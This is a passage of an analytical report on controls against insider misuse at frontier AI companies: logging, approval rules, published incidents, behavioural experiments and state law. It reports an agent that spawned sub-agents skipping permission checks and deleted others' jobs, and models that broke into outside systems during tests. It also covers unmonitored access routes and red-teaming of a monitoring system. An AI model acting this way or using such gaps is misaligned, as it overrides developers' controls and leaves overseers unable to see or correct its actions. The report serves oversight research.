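Company documents, survey answers and METR's review all suggest that monitoring of internal use is growing and is mainly meant to catch misbehaving models. These sources are not independent, which weakens the support their agreement provides. The institute relies on companies' publications and answers, and METR relied largely on Anthropic's report and correspondence. If a company misdescribed its own controls, the same error could appear in all three.

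The survey and the documents give almost opposite impressions of which companies have the strongest controls. Z.ai is the only company to have ticked the logging box in all three editions, though it has published no safety framework, while Anthropic has ticked none of the boxes despite publishing far more than its competitors. Some of the difference probably comes from how literally each company interprets the survey questions. Anthropic has disclosed that its monitoring is partial and that some staff have opted out of it, so it could not truthfully claim to analyse all interactions. Z.ai gives no comparable detail with its answers, and there is no outside review to check them against.

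A box left blank in the survey is no better evidence of a company's practice than a ticked one. OpenAI described expiring access grants in 2024 but has never ticked the box for time-limited access to helpful-only models. The grants may not cover those models, or OpenAI may prefer to answer in its own words. xAI, by contrast, has claimed both logging and restricted access in the survey, but the company documents described earlier mention neither.

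Access like METR's could resolve some of these conflicts with little effort. A reviewer could pick a helpful-only session at random, ask for the transcript and the access grant that allowed it, and check that the two match. The reviewer would learn more about a company's controls from checking 50 sessions this way than from another year of completed checklists, provided they drew the sample from the data centre's records and not from a list the company supplied.

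## What reported incidents show

xAI and Anthropic have each disclosed cases in which staff or contractors got past a control, or worked where none applied. Such cases are useful because they reveal how a control performed when somebody actually ran into it, which neither a policy document nor a survey answer can do.

### Two changes to Grok's system prompt

In February 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok briefly ignored sources that said Elon Musk, the company's founder, and Donald Trump were spreading misinformation. Users noticed an instruction to do so in its system prompt. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said that an employee had pushed the change without approval, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

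It happened again three months later, when somebody altered the prompt of the version of Grok that answers posts on X, Musk's social network, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The bot began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes a user who asked it to confirm a baseball player's salary and got an explanation of white genocide and an anti-apartheid song.

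The replies were public, so anybody could see that something was wrong. They stopped within a few hours and someone deleted many of them, but xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day. It then said, in a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, that the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and that whoever made it had bypassed the review process for prompts. By then xAI had reversed the change, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025).

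xAI promised that employees would no longer be able to modify Grok's prompt without review, and said it would set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers its automated systems missed. It also began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, where the public could comment on each change. Newsday found an instruction for Grok to be "extremely skeptical" and not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media.

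xAI already had a review rule in May, so what it lacked was a system that enforced the rule. Google's deployment check, described earlier, refuses to run a package without proof of review, whoever is deploying it. xAI's statement does not specify whether its new checks work that way. Publishing the prompts helps outsiders judge the approved wording, but it does not prove that the live bot is using that wording, and someone who can edit the live prompt can leave the public copy alone. The statement also leaves out who made the change, so outsiders cannot judge whether an extra reviewer would have stopped that person.

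There is little evidence on whether xAI kept its promise to have prompt changes reviewed. Grok also questioned the historical consensus on the Holocaust's death toll in May 2025, and The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI had not clarified whether the change of 14 May was to blame. In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic messages on X. xAI apologised and blamed an update to code upstream of the bot, saying the update had been live for 16 hours. It did not call the update unauthorised, so the episode does not prove that an employee evaded review again. Either colleagues reviewed the update and failed to see what it would do, or they did not review it and the promise was too narrow, because code that feeds text to a model can change its answers as much as the prompt can.

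### An employee's unlogged agents

Anthropic's most informative case about logging appears in its August 2026 Risk Report, as summarised by rud.is. Anthropic neither logged one employee's AI use nor covered it with offline monitoring, the automated review of transcripts after the event. The employee gave an agent an ordinary, open-ended task on a computing cluster that held very sensitive resources. Old instructions that nobody had revisited led the agent to start further agents without the usual permission checks, and the monitoring did not cover those agents either. One of them deleted a large number of jobs.

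Anthropic discovered the agent's deletions because the jobs were gone. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it cannot confirm this because there is no monitoring record.

Nothing suggests that the employee wanted the jobs deleted. But an employee who did want to sabotage a colleague's work could give the same explanation, and the company would have no transcript to check it against. A scheduler's records would normally show which account deleted a job, but not what the employee had asked for or how the agent had interpreted it. Investigators would therefore struggle to tell whether the cause was a careless instruction, a malicious one or a misbehaving model.

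The agent could evidently delete jobs that were not its own. If its permissions had covered only the jobs it had started, only one employee would have lost work from the same mistake. Least privilege might therefore have prevented the damage even without logging, though the company would still not have known that unmonitored agents were running on the cluster.

Anthropic has since added controls that it says would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the permission checks. It also conceded in the report that its monitoring "still doesn't cover all employees and all usage" on such clusters (quoted in thezvi, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*), and it announced wider monitoring two weeks later. thezvi comments that any particular mistake this stupid is unlikely, but one of them is bound to happen. That is a good argument for logging by default, because a company that decides person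 by person whose work to log has to guess correctly each time, and the people with a reason to be exempt may well be those who handle the most sensitive material.

### Filters that were off for eleven months

Anthropic pays outside vendors whose contractors chat with its models and rate the answers to produce training data. The company introduced filters in May 2025 to block help with biological weapons, but they did not run on these chats until April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) puts the number of people with access at roughly 50,000.

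A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the filters and the record of what they would have flagged, so nothing from these platforms reached a reviewer. The absence of alerts from 50,000 people could easily have passed for good behaviour. A company can guard against this by regularly testing every route to a model with a harmless message that should trigger an alert, and investigating if none arrives.

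The contractors had been vetted by their employers but not by Anthropic. Many vendors' checks could not have stopped even the less capable attackers Anthropic plans for. The company concedes that before April 2026 a vendor could probably have hired such an attacker for a role that involved testing the models' safeguards.

The raw transcripts had survived, so Anthropic later used its model Claude Sonnet 5 to read everything people had written on the platforms during those months and flag harmful biological content.

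| Source of the transcripts flagged as high risk | Number | How many staff reportedly read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, on the same platforms | 757 | Not reported |
| Deliberate tests of the safeguards | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everything else | 62 | 62 |
| Total | 1,197 | |

*The 378 is what remains of the total after subtracting the other two groups.*

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of the conversations could have had either a harmless or a harmful purpose. This is fairly strong evidence for the 62 transcripts but weaker evidence for the tests. If 35 of the 378 test transcripts had contained misuse, a random sample of 30 would have missed all of them about 5% of the time. The Next Web does not mention anyone reading the 757 transcripts from Anthropic's own teams. Most were probably legitimate work, but a search for misuse by insiders would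 have to include them, because testing is the best cover for an employee who wants dangerous answers.

Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised the risk of an attack, partly because most of the conversations were short. According to rud.is, the reasoning is that a would-be attacker needs repeated help over weeks, not a few exchanges. thezvi is less sure, because someone stuck on a single step might need only one good answer. The 133 million exchanges also average about 2,700 per contractor, so a contractor could have spread a long project over many short conversations. Counting suspicious exchanges per contractor would test for that better than measuring conversation length.

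The error also led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk at the time of its February 2026 Risk Report, which had not considered these platforms, from "very low" to "low". The company says the discovery points to an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". thezvi thinks this is the right thing to worry about. He says that if he heard someone had got around the filters, he would be at least as likely to suspect a route where the filters were not running as a clever prompt.

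### Contractors with a key to Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic learned of a second failure on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used it to query models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, which was not on general release. This route was open for several weeks. For roughly two of those weeks, it gave access to Mythos Preview without the filters that block biological content.

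An outsider alerted Anthropic, which contained the problem within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day. Anthropic says the contractors did not obtain model weights or customer data, or get into its core networks.

Anthropic deserves credit for responding quickly, but the contractors had already had access for weeks. According to thezvi, the company reviewed the logs of their conversations and judged the risk to be low, but nobody had acted on those logs until the tip arrived. thezvi would worry more about distillation, the use of a model's answers to train a rival, than about biological weapons. An automated rule could have compared each query with the key's assigned task and raised an alarm when a data-labelling key was used on an unreleased model. A key that worked only for the assigned models would have made that alarm unnecessary.

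This case is also the clearest example here of people with authorised access deliberately exceeding it. Companies tend to write their access policies for employees, but another firm had hired and vetted these contractors.

### How companies find out

| Incident | How long it lasted | How it came to light | What the company could check afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok prompt, May 2025 | Hours | Users saw the replies | Public replies, though someone deleted many |
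| Employee's agents | Not reported | Jobs disappeared | No monitoring record |
| Contractor filters | 11 months | Not reported | Transcripts, but no alerts |
| Vendor key | Several weeks | Outside tip | Logs of the conversations |

Routine log reviews reportedly did not raise the alarm in any of the three cases with a known origin. The monitoring may be weak, or companies may deal quietly with what it catches early, so that only the cases it misses grow serious enough to publish. Anthropic's researchers read about 50 suspicious transcripts a week, but the public does not know how many led to action against a person.

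Deliberate testing also finds gaps. A METR staff member spent three weeks in February and March 2026 attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which the company has fixed. None was as severe as those Anthropic already knew about. thezvi at first took this as good news, but then realised that it was not, because it meant the company already knew of worse weaknesses.

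A search of transcripts can also miss incidents. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the scan had overlooked a set of transcripts. Staff came across them in August while assembling material for METR and found a fourth incident, from January. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

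Those incidents concern the behaviour of models, but a search for misuse by staff would face the same difficulty. The first scan missed an incident because it did not include the relevant transcripts. The second search shows, however, that a company can screen hundreds of millions of old transcripts if it has kept them. Anthropic might not have searched in July if OpenAI had not disclosed its own incident.

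### Has an employee used a frontier model to seize power or harm outsiders?

None of these incidents is a confirmed case of that. The Grok changes come closest, because in both somebody used privileged access to slant what a widely used service told people about politics. But editing a prompt takes no advanced capability, and the May change lasted only hours. The contractors who reached Mythos Preview could have done more harm with it, but no harm is known and their purpose is not public.

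This offers little reassurance. Anthropic designed its two large searches to find biological content and signs of internet access. They might not flag an employee who asked an unreleased model to plan a blackmail campaign, or a manager who asked one to plan a takeover of the company. The people in these cases also weren't very good at hiding what they did, or weren't trying to. Grok's answers appeared in public, and people immediately noticed that the deleted jobs were gone. An insider who only wanted information would leave no such damage, and if they used an unlogged route, they would leave no transcript either.

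### Why the published cases are not a fair sample

The public hears of an incident only if somebody notices it and the developer publishes it. For example, a developer might have 100 incidents in a year, 20 with visible damage and 80 without. If it notices 90% of the first group and 5% of the second, it notices 18 + 4 = 22 incidents. If it publishes half of each group it notices, the public sees 11 incidents, of which nine (82%) had visible damage, compared with 20% of all incidents.

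*These figures are illustrative.*

Publishing incidents is still largely voluntary, although some laws now require companies to report certain serious ones. According to The Next Web, Anthropic says it publishes such failures partly so that other developers will check for the same gaps, but no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Ranking companies by their number of known incidents would therefore make the company that discloses the most look worse. xAI had less choice about disclosing Grok's failure because users had already seen the answers.

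Even Anthropic's account is incomplete. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allows redactions to protect sensitive details about matters such as training methods and the organisations it works with, and an incident at a vendor might involve either. The company also gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to its internal messages, documents and code, and had it check a draft of the Risk Report's section on misalignment for omissions. The resulting review described the section as candid and largely faithful, but objected that Anthropic had fully redacted one of the most informative incidents about its models' alignment when it could have published a less detailed version. A company's own model is not an independent auditor, but Anthropic published the criticism and called it fair.

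Outside reviewers have had to rely on what Anthropic tells them about incidents. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work for METR as relatively lightweight. They had only the company's internal version of the report, so they could not independently discover incidents it left out. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither, and METR expects different terms in future. Members of the US Congress have had the same problem. Anthropic reported three incidents in July, but there were others. In a follow-up letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, the members list questions the company had not fully answered, including whether those three were the only ones.

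thezvi was grateful for the Risk Report and had expected mistakes at least as bad as the ones in it. He regards the disclosures as modestly good news if they are representative and include a large share of the serious cases, and as bad news if they are a small part of a much larger set. The published incidents cannot settle which of these is true. They do establish that each gap existed, how long some of them lasted, and that a company with a large security team can overlook one for most of a year.

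A rising count would be just as hard to interpret. If the imaginary developer improved its logging enough to detect half of the quiet incidents, it would find 58 incidents (18 + 40) and publish 29 instead of 11, even though its staff had behaved no worse. A regulator or board that treated the increase as a failure would give the company a reason to stop looking for incidents.

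## What experiments and audits in other workplaces found

Measuring how much misuse a control prevents requires a comparison between people who work under it and similar people who don't, not just a count of incidents. No frontier developer is known to have published such a comparison for its own staff. The closest measurements come from hospitals and from laboratory experiments in which students played games for small sums of money. Auditors have also examined the two-person rule that the US National Security Agency (NSA) announced after the Snowden leak.

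### One official or two

Businesses and governments often call the two-person rule the four-eyes principle. *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) tested it on 192 participants in Munich. One player, the briber, could send an official up to 12 units of money, which the experimenter tripled. An official who accepted the money could do nothing in return, or pay 4 units to do the briber a favour. The favour earned the briber 16 units and cost the public 24, which came out of other participants' payments or a donation to charity. The same players stayed together for ten rounds.

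In half of the sessions, two officials had to agree before a deal could go ahead. If they disagreed, each saw the other's choice and decided again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for a minute. If that failed too, the honest choice took effect, so either official could block any deal.

Single officials completed corrupt deals 25% of the time. Pairs completed them 47% of the time when each official received the full bribe, and 42% when they split it. If each member of a pair had decided independently and behaved like a lone official, the rate would have been about 6% (0.25²).

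The messages the officials exchanged help explain the difference. When two officials disagreed at first about delivering the favour, the deal still went through 73% of the time if each received the full bribe and 53% of the time if they split it. Only about 12% of their statements mentioned the harm to others, while more than half were about earning more from the briber. Pairs also bargained better than individuals. They tended to turn down small bribes and reward large ones, which gave the briber a reason to pay more.

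Schikora's figures also allow a rough test of a stricter rule, under which each official's first answer is final. Both officials chose the favour in their first answers in 24% of rounds with full bribes and 22% with split ones. If they had given the same first answers under the stricter rule, it would have removed the increase in corruption, but pairs would have done hardly any better than one official alone.

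One difference between this experiment and an AI company favours the two-person rule. The experimenter gave each official a partner who shared the profits and could not report anyone. An engineer who wants to misuse a model has to find her own accomplice, and the first colleague she approaches may report her to the security team. That risk, which the experiment leaves out, is probably much of the rule's value. The experiment's result about disagreement is more worrying, because at a company the person arguing for approval has more than a minute to do so and may be the objector's manager.

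### When a second person helped

Other bribery experiments have produced conflicting results. *Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment* (Bühren, Li and colleagues, 2015) found that groups were more corrupt than individuals, both when offering and taking bribes. The participants were 504 students in Germany and China, according to its published dataset, *Converted data* (Li, Bühren and Frank, 2015).

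Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch applied the two-person rule to the side offering the bribe, so that two people had to agree to make the offer. This made no difference when the game was played once, but it reduced bribery when the game was repeated. In *How Do Intermediaries Affect the Effectiveness of the Four-Eyes-Principle?* (Fan, Ying and colleagues, 2019), the rule also reduced corruption, by making the outcome less certain. The benefit disappeared when the deal went through a go-between who knew the lowest bribe the official would take.

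| Experiment | Who had to agree | Effect, compared with one person deciding |
|---|---|---|
| Schikora | Two officials, who could exchange messages | Corrupt deals rose from 25% to 42–47% |
| Bühren and colleagues | Groups of three on each side, who could talk | More corruption on both sides |
| Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, single round | Two bribers, who could not talk | No effect |
| Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, repeated rounds | Two bribers, who could not talk | Less bribery |
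| Fan and colleagues, no go-between | Decision under the four-eyes principle | Less corruption |
| Fan and colleagues, informed go-between | Decision under the four-eyes principle | No net benefit |

Horten (2018), in *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle*, noticed that groups had become more corrupt in the earlier experiments that let them talk. Horten therefore ran a bribery game with 177 participants. Two officials always had to agree, but only some pairs could chat for 30 seconds first.

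Individual officials accepted a bribe 50% of the time without the chat and 52% with it, but the share of bribes that both officials accepted rose from 25% to 41%. Without the chat, the officials acted as if they had decided independently (0.5 × 0.5 = 25%). With it, they made the same choice 79% of the time instead of 50%, and they also both refused more often.

This is a student's seminar paper, and the evidence is weak. The players earned snacks, and the experimenter represented harm to society by tearing up a blank sheet of paper. The statistical test also appears to treat each bribe as a separate observation, although the same people made decisions in several rounds. But the result fits two experiments in CIBP's *Communication increases collaborative corruption*, in which pairs who had talked were more dishonest together, even if the conversation was casual and unrelated to the task.

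A company cannot stop colleagues from talking, and approvers sometimes need to ask the requester what a change does. But it can keep the approver's name from the requester until the decision is made, and have two approvers each answer before seeing the other's answer. A colleague who knows which approvers will approve anything plays the same role as the go-between in Fan and colleagues' experiment. Assigning approvers at random makes that knowledge much less useful.

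### Sharing the blame

A second person can also make a wrong act feel less serious. *Easier Together* (Verbel, 2024) compared two games with identical payoffs. In both, corruption gave an official and a second player 20 units each and cost a third player 40. In one version the official took the money alone, and in the other the official accepted a bribe the second player had offered. Participants were 9 percentage points more likely to choose corruption in the bribe version.

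The official had the final say in both games, regardless of the second player's involvement. Verbel thinks people felt less responsible because someone else had already agreed. A separate group of participants considered both acts very inappropriate, so a belief that bribery was acceptable probably does not explain the difference.

An approval system could have the same effect at an AI company. An engineer who submits a risky change may rely on the reviewer to catch any problem, while the reviewer assumes the engineer has already tested it. Recording each approver's name and what they checked would make the responsibility harder to share. The experiment did not test that remedy, and an approver whose career is at stake may feel responsible anyway.

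### Pairs who lie for each other

An approver often has to rely on something the requester reports, such as a test result. Weisel and Shalvi (2015), in *The collaborative roots of corruption*, studied a simple version of this with dice. The first player rolled a die in private and reported the number. The second player saw the report, then did the same with another die. If the two reports matched, each player earned that many euros, and otherwise neither earned anything. Each pair played 20 rounds.

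Honest players would match in one round out of six on average, or 16.7%. The 20 pairs in the main version reported matches in 81.5% of rounds. People who played both roles alone reported matches in 55%, so they lied too, but less. Half of the second players in the main version claimed a match in every round. Five first players reported a six in every round, and all five of their partners did the same.

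| Who played, and how the second roll was paid | Matches reported |
|---|---|
| Expected from honest players | 16.7% |
| One person rolling twice | 55% |
| Pair, both paid the matching number | 81.5% |
| Pair, second player paid €1 per match | 61% |
| Pair, second player paid €1 whatever happened | 41.5% |

Removing the second player's financial interest halved the number of matches. Removing the first player's interest had a similar effect, even though the second player decides whether there is a match. A repeat in the United Kingdom with 236 students produced similar results, and doubling the payments made no difference.

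This suggests that a company should not let an approver's bonus depend on whether the requester's model ships on time. But second players on fixed pay still reported two and a half times as many matches as honest players would, even though the extra matches benefited only their partners. Colleagues who like each other, or expect a favour in return, may also lie for each other. The experimenters could not see the dice, but an AI company's approvers can rerun a test instead of accepting the reported result.

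In *Collaborative Dishonesty* (2021), Leib, Köbis and colleagues combined this experiment with others, covering 87,771 decisions by 10,923 people. Joint lying was more common when financial incentives were high, when nobody outside the group suffered and when the study took place in a laboratory. People lied more when their partners did, and lying increased over successive rounds.

At a frontier developer, misuse of a dangerous model could hurt a great many people, which should make accomplices harder to find. But the rewards could be far larger than a few euros, and somebody helping a foreign state or a political cause may believe the harm is justified. The increase over time supports rotating approvers, so that the same two people do not approve each other's work for years. It does not show how often they should rotate, because these experiments usually lasted less than an hour.

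### A monitor with no share in the deal

In most of these experiments, nobody could report the cheats. Alysandratos, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *The behavioural foundations of international anti-bribery laws*, added reporting to a bribery game with 2,506 participants in nine countries. An investor could bribe a public servant at the expense of a third player. In some games, a monitor saw any offer and could give up 5 of their own 35 points to report it. A report had a 50% chance of taking 20 points from the investor.

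Investors offered substantially fewer bribes when a monitor was present, even though reporting cost the monitor points and earned none. A purely selfish monitor would therefore never report, and a purely selfish investor who understood this would ignore the monitor. The researchers attribute the drop in bribes to investors' belief that the monitor would report them. Those beliefs were often wrong. Investors feared monitors most in Germany, but monitors in the United States reported more.

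The second person in this experiment gained nothing from the deal, so their position was closer to a security reviewer's than to that of a teammate with a shared deadline. Alysandratos and colleagues conclude that authorities should publicise their enforcement, since a threat deters only people who believe in it. An AI company could tell its staff how many suspicious requests reviewers had referred for investigation, without naming anyone or explaining how they identified the requests.

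Two differences weaken the comparison. The monitor always saw the bribe, whereas a log reviewer has to find the misuse among millions of ordinary sessions. The monitors also had little to lose by reporting, but an employee who reports a senior executive may lose a job or a career and would need protection.

### Two nurses and one dose

Approvers also have to catch honest mistakes. Many hospitals require a second nurse to check certain medicines before a colleague gives them. Westbrook and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses in a children's hospital and compared what they saw with the patients' records.

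The researchers distinguished independent checks from primed ones. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the right dose without help. In a primed check, the first nurse shares information that could influence the second nurse's answer, such as "this is 5 millilitres, isn't it?" Hospital rules required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses gave 36 of these an independent check (1%) and 3,296 a primed one (93%). The other 231 had an incomplete check or none.

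For these doses, double-checking had no statistically significant link with errors. The odds of an error were an estimated 11% lower with a double-check, but the uncertainty range was from 35% lower to 21% higher. Only 36 of the checks were independent, too few to show whether independent checks work better. When nurses chose to make a second check that the rules did not require, the odds of an error were 29% lower. They may have paid more attention to a check they had chosen, but the nurses who asked for one may also have been more careful to begin with.

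*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama et al., 2020) reviewed 13 studies and found too little evidence that two nurses make fewer errors than one. The review leaves open whether double-checking fails or hospitals seldom do it as intended.

Engineers who approve a colleague's change usually read the colleague's summary first, so most code reviewers are primed too. The approval tool could show the change and its test results first, ask the reviewer to write down what the change does, and then reveal the summary. This would take longer, so it suits the few critical changes better than all 2,000 a day at the example company.

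Nurses and their colleagues want the patient to get the right dose, whereas a malicious engineer would write the summary to mislead the reviewer. Primed checks should therefore be even worse at stopping insiders than at catching mistakes. An AI company can measure this more easily than a hospital, which cannot plant wrong doses on a ward. The company could add harmless but clearly improper requests to the approval queue and count how many are approved. A hundred such requests would give an estimate of the failure rate to within about ten percentage points.

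### A warning after the log shows a breach

The most encouraging result on logging comes from a trial at a large academic medical centre, published in the medical journal *JAMA Network Open* in 2022. Hospital staff can often open the records of patients they are not treating, and some look up relatives, colleagues or celebrities. Of the employees flagged by the centre's software for doing this, 219 received a warning by email and 225 did not.

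Only four of those who received the warning did it again (2%), compared with 90 of the others (40%). The hospital had logged both groups' access in the same way, so a log that nobody follows up seems to deter few people who have already broken the rule.

At almost no cost, an AI company could email a warning whenever an employee uses a helpful-only model outside the stated project. Warnings would probably work best on people like those in the hospital trial, who were mostly curious or careless. A researcher planning to sell a model's answers might respond by finding a way to use the model without being logged. The trial could not have measured that, because it counted repeat offences with the same software that had caught the first ones.

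Breaches are also easier to flag in a hospital than at an AI company. Software can check whether a nurse is assigned to a patient, but it is much harder to tell whether a question about a toxin belongs to a chemistry evaluation. False accusations would harm morale, so a company might begin with rules that need little judgement, such as a ban on using a colleague's key. For the most serious misuse, the company should suspend the person's access first instead of sending a warning.

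### The NSA's two-person rule

Snowden had worked as a system administrator, and in 2013 the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, announced a two-person rule for staff with administrator access. A second person would have to take part when someone entered a sensitive server room or moved data onto removable media. Alexander also said the agency would cut its roughly 1,000 system administrators by about 90%.

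The Pentagon's inspector general later audited seven of the security measures the agency had adopted. The audit, dated August 2016 and published the next year with many redactions, found progress on some of them, including two-person control of access to data centres and machine rooms. But staff did not consistently lock the server racks. The agency also had not effectively reduced the number of people with privileged access or the number authorised to transfer data, and it had not fully introduced technology to monitor privileged users.

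It could not document how many privileged users it had started with because officials no longer had the spreadsheet with the count.

The audit measured whether the agency had put the controls in place, not whether they prevented leaks. It is still some evidence of how hard they are to introduce. The NSA had a large budget, legal power over its staff and a very recent reason to act, yet the work was unfinished three years later. A frontier developer is smaller and has fewer old systems, which should help, but it also hires quickly and constantly changes its infrastructure. Before it announces a cut in privileged access, it should at least count the accounts that have such access and store the list securely.

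## How boards, auditors and regulators can enforce record-keeping

The Pentagon's inspector general could demand the NSA's count of privileged users, even though officials had lost it. Few people outside a frontier developer could demand the equivalent. California's and New York's laws on frontier AI don't require companies to log what staff ask a model or to have a second person approve sensitive actions. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has clauses on internal use and insider threats, but they mention neither control. Companies must instead describe how they manage certain risks, keep to the description, report serious incidents and avoid false statements. An overseer who wants to see a log has to base the request on one of those duties.

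### California's SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Most of its duties fall on companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The clauses closest to staff access and records are these, from the copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025):

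| Section | Operative words | What they mean for staff use of models |
|---|---|---|
| 22757.12(a) | "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" | The company must have a public safety framework and follow it |
| 22757.12(a)(7) | "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties" | The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights, including from insiders |
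| 22757.12(a)(10) | "catastrophic risk resulting from the internal use of its frontier models" | The framework must describe how the company assesses and manages this risk |
| 22757.12(d) | "a summary of any assessment" | The state's Office of Emergency Services gets a summary of internal-use risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets |
| 22757.12(e) | "materially false or misleading statement" | The company must not make one about catastrophic risk or its own compliance |
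| 22757.12(f) | "retain the unredacted information for five years" | The company must keep whatever it blacks out of a published document |
| 22757.13(c) | "within 15 days of discovering the critical safety incident" | The company must report such incidents, or within 24 hours if they pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| 22757.15 | "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" | The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation |

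Of these rules, only the five-year rule requires a company to keep anything, and it covers documents, not logs. A company that redacts its description of how it logs staff queries must keep the full description for five years, but it could delete the logs after a week. The Office of Emergency Services receives summaries, and the Act gives it no power to demand the transcripts or test results behind them.

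The incident rules would also not cover many kinds of insider misuse. If a researcher copies a model's weights, the company must report it as unauthorised access only if it causes death or bodily injury. Another category covers harm from a catastrophe, which the Act defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain types. One type is a cyberattack that a model carries out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Read literally, that excludes an attack that an employee closely directs. Planning a seizure of power is not on the list either, although some of the acts involved might be.

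Pho (2026) reports that California's first AI safety law did not cover the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, called the omission a mistake.

### When a company breaks its own framework

The duty to follow a published framework is the most direct way to make record-keeping enforceable in California. A company might promise in its framework to log every session with a helpful-only model and keep the log for a year. If the Attorney General finds that some sessions went unlogged, the company has broken the law, even though the law has no provision on logging. A published two-person rule would become binding in the same way.

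This gives companies a reason to promise less. A careful lawyer will prefer "appropriate access controls" to a specific rule, because a court would struggle to test whether a company had kept the vaguer promise. A company also has 30 days after amending its framework to publish the new version with a justification, so it could stop logging a month before the public found out. The penalty applies to the framework that a company publishes under the Act, and that framework may leave out targets from the company's voluntary policies. Anthropic, for example, would probably not break this law by missing its January 2027 target for central development records.

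A company may violate SB 53 if a forged log entry leads it to make a materially false statement, but the forgery is not in itself a violation. The Act excuses statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances.

For example, suppose the company of 3,000 states in four quarterly summaries that it logs all use of helpful-only models, but 150 researchers can make and run such models on an unmonitored cluster. If a court treated each summary as a separate violation, the maximum penalty would be $4 million in California and $10 million in New York, where the law described below allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. But the company might owe nothing if its managers had reasonable grounds to believe the statement. An internal audit would make that defence harder to misuse, because managers who had read a report about the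 cluster could not claim they didn't know about it.

### Employees who report a breach

Regulators will often hear about an unlogged system only if an employee tells them. SB 53 bars developers from punishing "covered employees" who tell the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people within the company about a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

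However, California's AI law protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A security engineer who reviews logs would probably qualify. A cluster administrator ordered by the chief executive to switch off logging might not, and the definition does not mention contractors. The state's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed the group covered by the AI law.

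Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give each person who files a report monthly updates. Officers and directors see the reports at least quarterly, but the company need not share a report with an officer or director accused in it. That partly fills the gap in Anthropic's policy on complaints about the chief executive.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats much of SB 53 almost word for word, including the duty to follow one's own framework, the ban on false statements and the five-year rule for redacted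 text. The differences mostly make it stricter:

- Section 1421 requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each topic, which should make it harder to publish only vague promises.
- Under section 1422, a company that wants to send its internal-use summaries less often than every three months needs the regulator's agreement. In California it only has to give notice in writing.
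- The same section requires incident reports "within seventy-two hours" of the company determining, or having reason to believe, that a critical safety incident has happened.
- Section 1427 raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for each violation after the first.
- Section 1428 forbids large developers to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. An error can cost $1,000 for each day that it stays uncorrected.

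The disclosure statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, so a false entry there would not concern staff logs. The regulator will use the statement to identify the companies it oversees. That regulator is a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers and so has long experience examining other organizations' records, though not with AI.

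Section 1429 may matter more. It lets the office write rules to carry out the Act and consider "additional reporting or publication requirements". The office could perhaps use it to require companies to report how many people have helpful-only access or how many sessions they failed to log, without a new law. It is less clear whether the office could order a company to keep logs.

New York copied California's narrow definition of a critical safety incident but not its whistleblower rules. New York's Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, and that all three states' laws deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

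### The EU's code and the Commission's powers

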